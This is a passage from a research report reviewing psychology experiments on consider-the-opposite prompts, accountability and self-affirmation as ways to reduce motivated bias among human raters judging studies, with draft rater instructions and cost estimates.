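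A second experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues suggests that asking every rater for flaws would not solve the problem. They asked 31 students to estimate the chances of two political events after seeing an anchor of 20% or 80% that had supposedly been picked at random. Some students listed three arguments that an event would happen, some listed three that it would not, and some listed none. Arguments in favour raised the estimates and arguments against lowered them, whichever anchor the student had seen. The effect of the anchor did not change significantly.

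Writing arguments thus seems to shift a judgment toward those arguments, whether or not it was biased to begin with. If all raters had to list weaknesses, welcome and unwelcome studies might each lose a point, and the gap between their ratings would not change.

"Consider the opposite" refers to two different instructions. People in the death penalty experiment imagined a different result, while people in the anchoring experiments listed reasons why a number was wrong. Most of the encouraging evidence since 1984 is about listing reasons, but raters of evidence need to do something closer to imagining a different result.

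### How many reasons to ask for

Asking for too many reasons can make this method ineffective. Nagtegaal and colleagues cite an experiment by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) on hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one would have predicted it. Asking people for two reasons why things might have turned out differently reduced the bias, but asking for ten did not.

People appear to judge a view by how hard it is to think of objections, as well as by the objections themselves. Someone who thinks of four objections but struggles to find a fifth may decide that there is little to be said against the view, whereas someone who quickly thinks of two concludes that it has problems. In the worst case, the person who struggled ends up more confident in the view than before.

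This could be especially harmful for a motivated rater. Someone who dislikes a study can easily list its flaws but has trouble thinking of strengths. If asked for five strengths, they may find two, give up, and take this as confirmation that the study is poor, in which case the instruction would increase their bias.

Difficulty thinking of objections can also be a sign that the original judgment was right. The car experts listed an average of 2.67 arguments against the high price but only 1.33 against the low one. The low price was close to what a dealer would have paid, so there was less to say against it. If a form requires three objections before raters can continue, they will invent objections to sound studies.

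Before their main experiment, Nagtegaal and colleagues tested their scenarios on six academics and public employees, asking each for three reasons. The first two came easily but the third was harder, so the researchers settled on two. A designer can run the same test with a handful of raters in an afternoon. For a short quoted passage, which may describe a study in two sentences, a rater can often reasonably give only one reason.

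In a study of how people respond to retracted misinformation, Siebert and Siebert (2023) asked some participants to write at least three arguments for the opposite hypothesis and gave them an example to start from. They gave other participants three arguments already written. *Enhancing misinformation correction* (2024) reports that supplied arguments worked better than an older exercise in which people write explanations for all the possible hypotheses before reading. Supplying the arguments avoids the difficulty of writing them, but raters then depend on the person or AI system that wrote them.

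*In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a work on fact-checking by crowds, reviews research showing that people become less prone to anchoring and some other biases when they have to give arguments for their assessments. But it warns that asking for arguments can also introduce bias, because assessors become less inclined to criticise another assessor's judgment when it comes with a small set of facts as evidence. Raters should therefore not see one another's reasons until they have submitted their own ratings.

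Asking raters for reasons against their judgment is also different from asking for reasons for it. A box labelled "Explain your rating" encourages raters to defend their rating, and Little and Nunnari's second experiment suggests that people who know which side they must argue interpret the same information differently. Nagtegaal and colleagues add that writing reasons down may make people feel accountable, which could change their judgments by itself. A trial that compares a written prompt with no prompt cannot separate the effect of accountability from the effect of considering the reasons.

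### A prompt or a training course

A designer could train raters once, before they start, instead of prompting them on every item. A 2025 meta-analysis of 54 trials of debiasing training found an average effect of *g* = 0.26 (*g* is a version of *d* with a small correction for sample size). This means the average trained person does better than about 60% of untrained people. The improvement is small, and it was measured with tests of bias, so it cannot be subtracted directly from a congeniality gap.

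The content of the training seems to matter. *'Consider the Opposite'* (van Brussel, Timmermans and colleagues, 2020) reports a preregistered experiment that compared five conditions among 132 university students. Three groups watched an instructional video on the consider-the-opposite strategy and then practised it. Afterwards, one of these groups received the correct answers, another received fully worked examples, and the third received no feedback. A fourth group only watched the video, and a fifth had no training.

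Students who received feedback did better on later confirmation-bias problems than those who did not. Worked examples were no better than correct answers alone, though with about 26 students per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. None of the training helped with problems involving other biases. The tests, especially the one before training, also had low reliability, so students' scores depended a good deal on chance. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with selected groups of questions.

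For a rating task, this suggests having raters practice on items that closely resemble the real ones, then showing them the correct answers. The practice items could be studies constructed like the ones used to measure discernment. A general video about bias would be easier to produce, but the psychoeducation arm of the 2023 registered report gives little reason to rely on one.

Two studies offer more hope that training can work outside the laboratory. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, gave a single training session to 290 graduate students in three professional programmes. Course schedules determined whether students had the training before or after they solved a business case. Nobody told the students that the case was related to bias. It was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and one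 of the solutions appealed to people who looked only for evidence that fitted their first hypothesis.

Trained students were 19% less likely to choose that inferior solution. The figure was 29% in an earlier version of the paper. The reason for the change is unclear, and the lower figure, from the journal version, is the one to use. Who had the training first depended on the course timetable rather than a random draw, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The hidden test is still valuable, because students who don't know their bias is being measured can't be trying to look unbiased.

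Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) report that debiasing training also reduced confirmation bias in national risk analysts, professionals who assess threats to a country. Scopelliti and Morewedge worked on both this study and the field test, so no independent team has yet confirmed the effect in professionals.

A student solving a business case may be attached to a first guess, but probably not in the way that people are attached to their views on abortion or the death penalty. Training may therefore help raters test a hypothesis properly without making them any fairer to conclusions they dislike. Raters must also remember the technique days later, after many other items, and notice when an item calls for it. An on-screen prompt removes the need to remember, which is a good reason to combine it with training. Raters could practise the technique with feedback, then see a prompt on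 the items where it matters.

### A draft instruction

For the death penalty study from the start of the report, the prompt might read:

> Suppose this study had used the same method but found the opposite result, with a higher murder rate in the state *without* the death penalty in eight of the ten pairs. Would any feature of the method then have mattered more or less to you? Name one, or write "none". Now rate how well this method could answer the question. Choose a rating you would give whichever way the result had come out.

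The prompt states the opposite result, so raters don't have to construct it themselves. It works for raters on either side of the issue, because a feature that would matter "more" or "less" can be a strength or a weakness, and the designer doesn't need to know the rater's views. Raters need to name only one feature and can answer "none". They answer before giving their rating, when they have no verdict to defend.

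It belongs only beside the narrow question about method, because its last sentence would be bad advice for a rater judging overall credibility.

The prompt is about 80 words long and takes around 20 seconds to read the first time. Thinking and typing a few words might take another 25. At 45 seconds an item, 1,000 items with three raters each would need 37.5 extra hours of paid work. Dropping the written answer would save roughly half of that time but remove the only sign that raters had considered the opposite result. Showing the prompt only on contested subjects where the panel has a measurable gap would cost less. These times are rough estimates, and a pilot would give better ones.

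The most likely failure is that raters stop thinking about the prompt. After twenty items, many will type "none" without reading. A rising share of "none" answers or a falling response time would reveal this. Showing the prompt on a random third of the contested items might slow the decline in attention.

A more basic problem is that the prompt relies on raters to predict their own reactions. A rater who doesn't notice their own double standard may imagine the reverse result, feel sure they would have given the same mark, and be wrong. Asking raters for a specific feature is meant to make them look at the method again instead of relying on their opinion of themselves, but a trial would be needed to show whether it does.

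The prompt could also make fair raters less accurate. Mussweiler and colleagues point out that people who correct for an influence that never existed will distort an accurate judgment. A rater with no view on the death penalty might take the prompt as a hint that they are being too harsh, and raise a mark that was correct.

Some evidence has no clear opposite. If a death penalty study finds no difference in murder rates, the opposite result could be that the penalty deters murder or that it encourages it, and a rater may welcome only one of these. The designer could write both into the prompt. A quotation from a statute or an encyclopedia has no result to reverse, so the prompt should not appear beside it.

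## Telling raters they will have to justify their ratings

Consider-the-opposite relies on raters to check their own judgments, whereas with predecisional accountability, raters know before they see any evidence that someone else may ask about their judgments. This gives them a reason to look for objections they would otherwise miss.

The effect of having to justify a rating depends largely on who will hear the justification. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of the research on accountability, assumes that people want approval and avoid mental effort when they can. Someone who knows what the audience thinks can win approval with little effort by agreeing. For example, a rater who has to explain a verdict to a known opponent of the death penalty can judge studies that find no deterrence less critically.

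A rater who doesn't know the audience's views can't pick a safe answer. The rater has to imagine what a critic on either side might say, and may then notice that ten pairs of states is a small sample whichever way the result came out. Tetlock calls this preemptive self-criticism, and it has to happen before the rater takes a position. Afterwards, backing down would look weak, so the rater puts the same effort into justifying the verdict, which Tetlock calls defensive bolstering.

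### Tetlock's experiments

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested this account on 325 people, who gave their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous. Others expected to justify them in a taped conversation with another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, as conservative, or not at all. Some people wrote down their thoughts on the issues before marking their attitudes on a scale, and the rest did so afterwards.

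Coders scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, the degree to which a person recognises different sides of an issue and connects them. A participant who called the death penalty barbaric and couldn't see why anyone had trouble understanding this scored 1. Another, who was torn between disgust at some crimes and fear of executing an innocent person, scored 3.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, attitudes first | Liberal attitudes (1-7), thoughts first | Liberal attitudes (1-7), attitudes first |
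|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

An audience with unknown views raised complexity by half a point among people who wrote their thoughts before marking their attitudes, but lowered it by a quarter of a point among people who marked their attitudes first. When people wrote their thoughts first and knew the audience's views, they shifted their attitudes toward those views. Those expecting a liberal audience ended up 1.1 points more liberal than those expecting a conservative one.

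The people who marked their attitudes first had also known about the conversation from the start, so early notice does little good if raters must then give a verdict straight away. The benefit was also modest in absolute terms, since even the most thoughtful group averaged only about 2, below the score for clearly seeing two sides of an issue.

These opinions had no right answers, but Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, used a task that did. Participants read how real people had answered 16 items on a personality test, then predicted how the same people had answered another 16. One group expected to remain anonymous, another learned before reading the answers that they would have to justify their predictions, and a third learned this only after reading them.

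The group with early notice formed more complex impressions, predicted more accurately and had more realistic confidence than either of the other groups. The group with late notice also learned before making its predictions that it would have to justify them, so the benefit seems to arise while people are taking in the evidence. A notice beside the "submit" button would therefore come too late.

Expecting to justify a judgment does not always make it more accurate. Ruscio (2000), in *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction*, modelled his procedure on Tetlock's. He asked 112 students to predict, from psychological test scores, how antisocial each of 100 men was. Half expected to justify their strategy in front of their peers, on tape. Their confidence was more realistic under some conditions, but their predictions were no more accurate. Ruscio had expected this because earlier work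 suggested that accountability makes people consider more information without making them better at picking out the useful parts.

### Giving weight to irrelevant details

Tetlock did some of that earlier work himself. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked 160 students to predict another student's grade average from the number of hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Some participants also read facts unrelated to grades, for example that he was cheerful or played tennis a few times a month. The researchers told everyone to answer 3.0, the average, if they felt they had no useful information.

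Irrelevant facts pulled predictions toward the average, especially among participants who expected an interview about their judgments. In that group, predictions were 0.62 points from the average when participants knew only the study hours and 0.11 points away when they also had the irrelevant facts, a reduction of more than four-fifths. Among participants who expected anonymity, the distances were 0.58 and 0.32, a reduction of a little under half. Accountable participants worked hard to find meaning in the irrelevant facts. One decided that a cheerful student must be superficial, and so likely to get poor grades.

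When the accountable participants knew only the hours, their predictions were about as extreme as anyone's. When they read further facts that pointed the same way, their predictions were more extreme than other people's. They were therefore not just retreating to the middle of the scale to avoid criticism. This gives some reason to doubt that accountable raters will give everything a middling mark, at least where the evidence is clear.

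Short descriptions of studies often include irrelevant details, such as the university's name, the size of the grant or the lead researcher's prizes. Raters who expect to justify their ratings may feel obliged to use all of these details, and may then give sound and unsound studies more similar marks. This would reduce discernment even if the congeniality gap shrank. A trial could check for this effect by adding a few irrelevant details to some of the test studies.

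### The right kind of audience

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research to work out when accountability reduces bias, when it does nothing and when it makes bias worse. They concluded that it is most likely to produce self-critical thought when people learn of it before forming an opinion, and when the audience:

- has views that they don't know
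- wants them to be accurate
- cares how they reached the judgment, and not which judgment they reached
- is reasonably well informed
- has a legitimate reason to ask

Each condition rules out a way to satisfy the reviewer without thinking carefully. Raters who think the reviewer mostly wants speed will work quickly. If the reviewer knows little about research, raters can satisfy them with some technical vocabulary. Raters who suspect that the review is an excuse to cut their pay have more reason to write whatever is hardest to dispute than to think harder.

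Accountability, even to an ideal audience, can only correct errors that raters could avoid by trying harder. In the death penalty example, a rater who has never come across the idea that states may keep the penalty *because* they have many murders is unlikely to think of it just because they expect to justify their rating, so they need training. Accountability is better suited to a rater who knows the objection but raises it only against unwelcome studies.

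### Raters who can guess the wanted answer

The first condition is hard to meet in ordinary workplaces. In *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on accountability, Sluga gives the example of managers who have to answer to the employees they appraise. The employees want high ratings, and they often get them. *Do the Right Thing* found a similar problem in advertising, where accountability could lead managers to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, instead of the most accurate information.

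The experiment closest to a rater's situation is in *The social context of accountability*, where 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. Some expected feedback from a supervisor on their written justifications, a reward for accurate ratings, or both. Half of the women also heard that the supervisor had rated the interviewer negatively.

Accountable raters who knew the supervisor's opinion gave harsher ratings than the others, and the overall level of their ratings was less accurate. According to Tetlock's theory, raters who were accountable but did not know the supervisor's opinion should have benefited. The experiment found no evidence that they thought in more complex ways or distinguished better between aspects of the interviewer's performance. This is a single experiment on judgments of a person, but the results are discouraging because it tested roughly what a designer would want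 to do.

Raters of AI systems' answers usually have some idea of what their employer wants. They may know the company's public positions, and they will notice if all the examples of weak evidence in the guidelines come from one side of a political argument. They will also notice which of their ratings reviewers correct. Raters can therefore form a belief about a reviewer's views on the death penalty even if the reviewer never mentions it.

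Scoring raters on their agreement with one another creates a known audience too. Suppose three-quarters of a panel favour the death penalty and mark a contrary study as weak. A rater who thinks the study is sound will match a randomly chosen colleague 75% of the time by calling it weak, and only 25% of the time by answering honestly. As more raters work this out, agreement rises, and the ratings will seem to be improving because high agreement is usually taken as a sign of quality.

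The congeniality gap can't detect this kind of conformity either. Suppose all raters decide their employer doesn't believe in deterrence. On the scale from -8 to 8, they give the study against deterrence a 3 and the study for it a -1. The proponents' gap is then -4 and the opponents' gap is 4, so the average is zero, the same as for a perfectly fair panel.

To catch this, a designer has to look at the raw averages for the two versions of the study. Here both camps rate one version four points higher, even though the method is the same. The difference could also mean the two versions are poorly matched, so the designer needs a comparison group that expects no review. If the difference appears only among raters who expect a review, that expectation caused it.

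### Process and outcome

Process accountability means answering for how one reached a judgment, and outcome accountability means answering for whether the judgment was right. According to Sluga, process accountability worked better in most experiments that compared the two. The usual explanation is that it makes people weigh the information more carefully, though the evidence for this is mixed.

The largest test here had the opposite result. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, studied 1,850 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament. The forecasters gave probabilities for up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before a certain date. They all had the same training in good forecasting practice. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be accountable for their process, their outcomes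 or both equally.

Forecasters in the process group received a monthly score. Half of it came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of their written explanations. The outcome group received Brier scores, which measure the squared distance between a forecast and what happened and range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (completely wrong). A forecaster who gives 75% to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.

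When Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.277, the group with both kinds of accountability 0.297, and the process group 0.330. On a question with two possible answers, these scores correspond to always assigning the correct answer a probability of 63%, 61% and 59%, respectively. The differences are small. Individual forecasters in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group did better on later ones.

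In a separate comparison, forecasters with no accountability did much worse than forecasters accountable for outcomes, scoring 0.411 against 0.282. This looks like strong support for accountability in general. But the unaccountable group also received no training and no feedback, and Chang and colleagues warn that the two groups were not well matched. (Training probably wasn't the reason, since outcome-accountable forecasters did just as well without it.)

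Members of the outcome group had an advantage that raters lack: they learned what had happened about three times a month on average, and could learn from it. No later event will settle whether a death penalty study used a sound method. The nearest equivalent is a set of test items with flaws that experts agree on, and raters can benefit from learning the correct answers to those. For all other items, scoring outcomes means scoring agreement with other raters or with the employer, which brings back the known audience. Process accountability is the better choice for contested items mainly because it avoids this problem.

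The tournament also gives a reason not to rely too much on raters' explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts after seeing 10.6% of the process group's explanations and 8.2% of the outcome group's, but the changes that followed the process group's explanations did not improve accuracy any more than the others did. People who expected marks for their explanations had learned to write more convincing ones. A reviewer who rewards raters for persuasive reasons may likewise get more convincing explanations without more accurate ratings.

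### Political evidence and replications

None of these experiments had participants judge a study whose conclusion they liked or disliked. The older findings concern other errors, such as overconfidence or giving too much weight to first impressions. The same self-criticism would plausibly help with motivated evaluation, but someone who wants a study to be wrong, unlike someone who merely made up their mind too soon, may prepare for a critic by working out an answer to each likely objection.

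In a 2014 survey experiment on an American energy law, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook encouraged some participants to form an accurate, even-handed opinion and told them they would later have to justify it. This reduced the influence of party endorsements. However, these participants received both the encouragement and the duty to justify, so either could have been responsible. The experiment also measured support for a law, not ratings of evidence.

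The replication record for accountability in general is weak. Sluga found almost no independent replications of research on process and outcome accountability. A well-known 1992 experiment found that people put less money into a failing project when they had to justify how they made their decisions. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one replication attempt, which failed. In *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse*, Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023) tried to explain an earlier finding that accountability reduces loss aversion. In their first two experiments, neither kind of accountability had any effect on loss aversion.

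The failures on money and losses suggest that the effects of accountability are less dependable than the older literature implies, though they don't refute Tetlock's findings on complex thought. None of these experiments tests accountability as directly as the 2023 registered report tested consider-the-opposite, so a designer should treat accountability as a promising idea to test.

### Written reasons and random review

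Tetlock's account, applied to raters, suggests asking them for a short written reason, telling them before they see the item that someone may review it, and not disclosing the reviewer's views. Reviewing everything would be expensive, so it makes sense to review a random sample.

In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen had participants learn to estimate how toxic invented bugs were from features such as leg length. In 20 randomly chosen training trials out of 250, some participants had to explain their estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it. They knew from the start that they would have to do this, but not in which trials.

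The explanations made no difference to accuracy, either in the first experiment, with 144 people, or in the second, which had 110 people and used a simpler rule for toxicity. Their only effect was to make people slightly less confident immediately afterward. The quality of an explanation was also almost unrelated to its writer's accuracy, so a reviewer could not have used it to identify the best judges.

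These participants had no motivated bias to correct, because they had no stake in whether imaginary bugs were toxic. Hoffmann and colleagues also suggest that a few written explanations may create too little social pressure, and that expecting an interview might create more. Tetlock's participants expected a taped conversation about their judgments. An occasional text box that no one seems to read is a much weaker form of accountability, so there is little reason to expect the same effect from it.

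A notice shown before each contested item might read:

> You are about to see a study. Before you rate its method, write down its main strength and its main weakness, in a few words each. If you see none, write "none". We pick about one rating in 20 at random. A reviewer trained in research methods will read it and may call you to ask how you reached it. Our reviewers hold different views on these topics. They check whether you used a standard you would also apply to a study with the opposite result, not whether they or other raters agree with you.

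As with the consider-the-opposite prompt, raters write before they rate, and the wording suits either side of the issue. They can answer "none," so they don't have to turn an irrelevant detail into an objection. Raters also read in the notice that reviewers disagree with one another. Tetlock could leave the audience undescribed because his participants had little basis for guessing its views, but raters who are told nothing about the reviewers will probably assume that the reviewers share the employer's views.

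Everything in the notice has to be true. The employer needs reviewers on both sides of the contested subjects, and those reviewers have to make the calls. Ruscio held the discussions he had promised, partly so that students who heard about the experiment from others would believe they would take place. Raters on a panel also talk to one another, and they will soon stop believing the notice if none of them has ever had a call.

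For 1,000 items with three raters each, reviewing one rating in 20 means 150 reviews, or ten hours of a reviewer's time at four minutes each. Writing the strengths and weaknesses takes longer, about 25 hours if raters spend 30 seconds per rating. These times are guesses, and calls would add to them. A rater who completes 40 items has an 87% chance of at least one review, so raters should notice even a low review rate.

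Raters may mind having to justify their ratings less than one would expect. In the 1989 experiment on political opinions, people who expected to justify themselves were more nervous than the others (4.3 against 3.1 on average, on a seven-point scale), but they also liked the experiment more and had more fun.

That experiment took a single session, while raters may work on the same panel for months. If a reviewer keeps questioning ratings that favour one side, raters will gradually work out the reviewer's views, which they didn't know at the start. Rotating the reviewers would slow this down, as would limiting their comments to points about the method that would apply whatever the result.

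## Self-affirmation exercises before rating

Raters who expect to justify their ratings have a reason to examine a study more carefully, but they may still badly want it to be wrong. Self-affirmation exercises are meant to weaken that desire.

The psychologist Claude Steele proposed in 1988 that people try to maintain a general sense of themselves as competent and good. Their political views can be part of that sense. A supporter of the death penalty may take pride in protecting victims, and a study that finds no deterrent effect threatens that pride by suggesting that executions protect nobody. Finding fault with the study removes the threat. But people can draw self-worth from many sources. If the supporter has just been thinking about being a good friend, their self-worth depends less on being right about the death penalty, and the study becomes easier to accept.

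In *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000) expected affirmation to work because it reminds people of something valuable about themselves that has nothing to do with the issue. This is different from expecting confident people to be fairer. The paper notes that in earlier research, people with high self-esteem had been harder to persuade, presumably because they trusted their own opinions.

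The theory also limits where the exercise can help. A reader whose identity is not at stake has nothing to defend.

### What participants do

In the usual exercise, participants see a list of about 11 qualities and values, such as a sense of humour, athletics, creativity and relations with friends. They choose the one that matters most to them, describe a few occasions when it was important and made them feel good about themselves, and write a short story about one of these. In the first of the experiments published in 2000, this took up to 13 minutes. The researchers left out values, such as religion, that might be relevant to the political issue.

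Control participants often list everything they have eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours. Cohen and colleagues chose this task because students tend to turn almost any writing about themselves into an affirmation.

They also hid the purpose of the exercise, because people resist persuasion more when they expect it. In the first experiment, they told participants that the study was about memory and that the writing tested their recall of personal events.

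### The experiments of 2000

The first experiment had 72 students with strong views on the death penalty, 47 in favour and 25 against. Each read a four-page scientific report, invented by the researchers, that contradicted their views. The report had two versions with opposite results. In one, murder rates were higher in 12 of 14 states after they adopted the death penalty, and in the other they were lower.

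Students then rated how reasonable, informed and politically slanted the report's authors were, and gave their own views on the death penalty and its effects. On a standardised average of all these answers, affirmed students scored 0.18 and the others -0.23, a *d* of roughly 0.7. Overall attitudes to the death penalty moved toward the report by similar amounts in both groups, 1.74 points on a 13-point scale among affirmed students and 1.56 among the others.

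Cohen and colleagues tried a stronger affirmation in their second experiment, with 80 students. The students took a supposed test of social perceptiveness, guessing from photographs what people were thinking or how they were related. The experimenter told half of the students that they had scored in the top 5% and interviewed them about why they had done so well. The other half heard nothing about their scores. All the students then read a report that opposed their own view of the death penalty.

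This time affirmed students' attitudes did shift further toward the report, by 1.93 points on a seven-point scale compared with 1.25 for the others. Ratings of how convincing the report was, which are closer to a rater's job, rose from 4.13 to 4.70, but the rise narrowly missed significance (*p* = .055) and came almost entirely from women. An employer could hardly use this version, since it would have to lie to raters about their abilities.

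Neither experiment could test whether self-affirmation narrows the congeniality gap, because no students read a report they agreed with. Affirmation may have made students more agreeable about any report they read.

The third experiment deals with that problem. In it, 64 students with strong views on abortion read a debate between a pro-choice and a pro-life advocate, did the writing exercise, and then rated both advocates. On nine-point scales, unaffirmed students rated the advocate on their own side 1.74 points higher than the opponent. Among affirmed students the difference was 1.00 points, about 43% smaller.

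Most of this came from lower marks for the student's own side (5.76 instead of 6.17). The opponent's marks rose from 4.43 to 4.76, which could easily be chance. General agreeableness can't explain this pattern, and it is encouraging for rating tasks, where leniency toward welcome evidence is hard to catch. The reduction seems to have come mainly from pro-choice students, though, whose gap fell from 2.35 to 1.03 while that of pro-life students barely changed. (The paper prints the two pro-choice means the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

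The evidence that the exercise reduces bias by raising self-regard is weaker. Students who felt better about themselves showed less bias, with a correlation of -.31, and their mood made no significant difference. But the exercise raised self-regard only slightly, from 6.79 to 7.15 on a nine-point scale, a difference that was not significant.

These experiments are good for their time, but they are small and several of the main results only just reached significance, so they may exaggerate the effect, as the 1984 experiments may have. They also did not measure discernment. The researchers made up the death penalty reports, so finding one more convincing did not make a student's judgment more accurate.

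### Eleven experiments with little effect

Later researchers applied the idea to politics. *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (Lyons, Farhart and colleagues, 2021) lists 13 such experiments by other researchers, all reporting some effect. Nine had fewer than 200 participants, and three of those had fewer than 50. The effects also tended to depend on a further condition that varied from study to study, such as the person's party, their existing attitude, or how strongly they identified as American. In one experiment, affirmation pushed people with different views of the environment further apart.

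Lyons and colleagues report 11 experiments of their own, which eight teams ran independently between 2008 and 2016. The teams measured belief in conspiracy theories, hostility to the other party, factual beliefs and ratings of news articles. Because the theory predicts an effect only among people who feel threatened, the main analysis tests whether affirmation weakened the influence of party or prior attitude. Affirmation had no consistent effect. With every outcome rescaled to 0–1, the pooled estimate was 0.00 (95% confidence interval -0.011 to 0.006). An average over such different outcomes means little by itself, however.

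The table gives estimates from the tasks closest to judging evidence. The "prior view" column shows how much party or attitude influenced the answers of people who did not affirm, per step of the scale each study used. If affirmation reduces that influence, the estimates in the last column should have the opposite sign to those in the "prior view" column.

| What participants saw | What they judged | People | Prior view | Change with affirmation (95% interval) |
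|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article: climate change is real | Quality and credibility of the article | 220 | -0.03 | 0.01 (-0.06 to 0.07) |
| Article: climate change is mostly hype | Quality and credibility of the article | 235 | 0.00 | 0.01 (-0.06 to 0.07) |
| Graph of insurgent attacks in Iraq | Whether attacks had risen or fallen | 525 | 0.11 | 0.00 (-0.04 to 0.05) |
| News video on a biofuels law | Risks and benefits of biofuels | 274 | 0.10 | 0.00 (-0.08 to 0.08) |
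| Graph of global temperatures | Whether temperatures had risen | 121 | 0.01 | -0.06 (-0.23 to 0.10) |
| Graph of global temperatures | Whether humans cause warming | 122 | 0.16 | -0.31 (-0.62 to -0.01) |

The task in the first two rows seems the most relevant to raters, since participants rated an article on 16 questions about its credibility, its quality and how much they liked it. However, party made almost no difference to the control group's ratings, so affirmation had hardly any bias to remove. A separate analysis of the 129 Republicans is more useful. They rated the article that treated climate change as real about 0.07 lower than the other article, a difference just short of significance, and affirmation did not narrow it. With so few people, a moderate benefit could have gone undetected.

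The Iraq experiment is more informative. People who favoured withdrawing American troops were more likely to believe that attacks had increased, although the graph in front of them showed a fall. Affirmation did not change this difference, and the interval is narrow enough to rule out a reduction of half or more.

The last row has the only clearly significant result in the predicted direction, but it is hard to take seriously. The estimated change is almost twice as large as the difference it was supposed to reduce, and the same graph did not significantly change what people believed about temperatures. Lyons and colleagues report 23 such estimates, so about one significant result would be expected by chance.

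These results also have a selection problem. In 2018, the lead researcher asked colleagues for unpublished studies of affirmation in politics, whatever their findings, and included all that came in. People whose experiments had worked had probably published them already, so the request would mostly turn up failures. The collection therefore can't show how often affirmation works, but it does show that the published record left out a good deal of contrary evidence, some of it from much larger samples.

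Lyons and colleagues also stress that their experiments were conceptual extensions, not close replications. Each team applied the exercise to a new outcome, and none repeated the death penalty reports or the abortion debate. Lyons and colleagues nonetheless conclude in a plain-language summary that researchers should spend less time and money on this approach.

### Timing, threat and salience

Defenders of self-affirmation can reply that the exercise only works under certain conditions, which these teams did not meet.

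*When self-affirmations reduce defensiveness* (2010) reports four experiments in which affirmation helped only if it came before people began to respond defensively. Affirmation after a threat still worked if they had not yet reached a defensive conclusion. This fits the abortion experiment, where students wrote their affirmations after reading the debate but before being asked to judge it. Timing may also explain the poor results of five of the 11 later experiments. Those five showed participants no new information and asked about parties, conspiracies or policies on which many had made up their minds years before. The other six presented information after the exercise, as the theory requires, and did no better.

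Another condition is that the threat must be real. Cohen and colleagues picked students with extreme views and gave them the most persuasive material they could write, and a graph of job numbers may not threaten anyone in the same way. None of the 11 experiments deliberately varied the threat, and according to Lyons and colleagues, neither did the earlier political studies that found an effect. So nobody has shown that threat explains why some studies found an effect and others didn't. In the Iraq and biofuels experiments, prior views clearly influenced the answers. If identity threat caused that influence, affirmation should have reduced it.

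For affirmation to work, people may also need to have their political identity in mind. In three experiments from 2007, with between 35 and 43 students each, the effect of affirmation depended on whether researchers had first primed participants to think about their convictions or commitments. But the comparison group had written about failing to live up to an important value, so some of the difference may come from that group feeling worse rather than from affirmed people feeling better. Lyons and colleagues add that asking about political parties is enough to bring party identity to mind, and most political surveys ask about them.

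The most plausible defence of the theory is probably that the exercise was too weak. In the largest of the 11 experiments, with about 3,800 people, participants could move on after 30 seconds. Some may have typed a line about their sense of humour and felt no different. Researchers rarely check whether an affirmation has worked, because asking people how they feel about themselves might affirm them too. So when an experiment fails, they can't tell whether the theory is wrong or the exercise was too weak. This defence is less useful to anyone running a panel, because paid online workers are likely to rush through the exercise in the same way.

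Hanel, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, tested whether self-affirmation helps people tell strong arguments from weak ones. They asked 303 people, most of them students at an English university, to rate eight arguments for keeping tuition fees at £9,250 a year. A pilot group had judged four of the arguments strong and four weak. About half of the participants opposed the fees. Affirmation did not help participants tell the strong arguments from the weak ones, and it did not change how persuasive they found the arguments, whatever their own position.

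Self-affirmation did make people behave somewhat more humbly in a later group discussion (*d* = 0.27), as judged by linguists who did not know who had done the exercise. Raters who work alone have no group discussion, so this finding does not directly apply to them.

Hanel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which affirmed people did distinguish better between strong and weak arguments, but only if they considered the issue highly important. They suggest that their own participants, who had to discuss the arguments, examined them closely with or without affirmation. That seems doubtful, because participants rated the strong arguments only 0.27 points above the weak ones on a seven-point scale. A better defence is that the researchers did not set out to create a threat, and these students had already agreed to pay the fees.

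### The missing replication

The debate needs a close replication of the 2000 experiments with several hundred people, preferably at several sites. Nobody appears to have published one as of December 2026.

In the nearest recent work, a registered report titled *Self-Affirmation and Prejudice Against Religious Groups*, Alnajjar, Badea and Sternberg asked 602 French adults to affirm humour, secularism or neither, and then measured their prejudice against Muslims and Christians. According to the theory, affirming a value unrelated to the threat works best, so affirming humour should have reduced prejudice, but it did not. Affirming secularism did reduce negative feelings, which the researchers had not predicted. Because the study measured attitudes toward people, the results are weak evidence about how anyone would judge a study, but they make it harder to be confident about which value a rater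 should write about.

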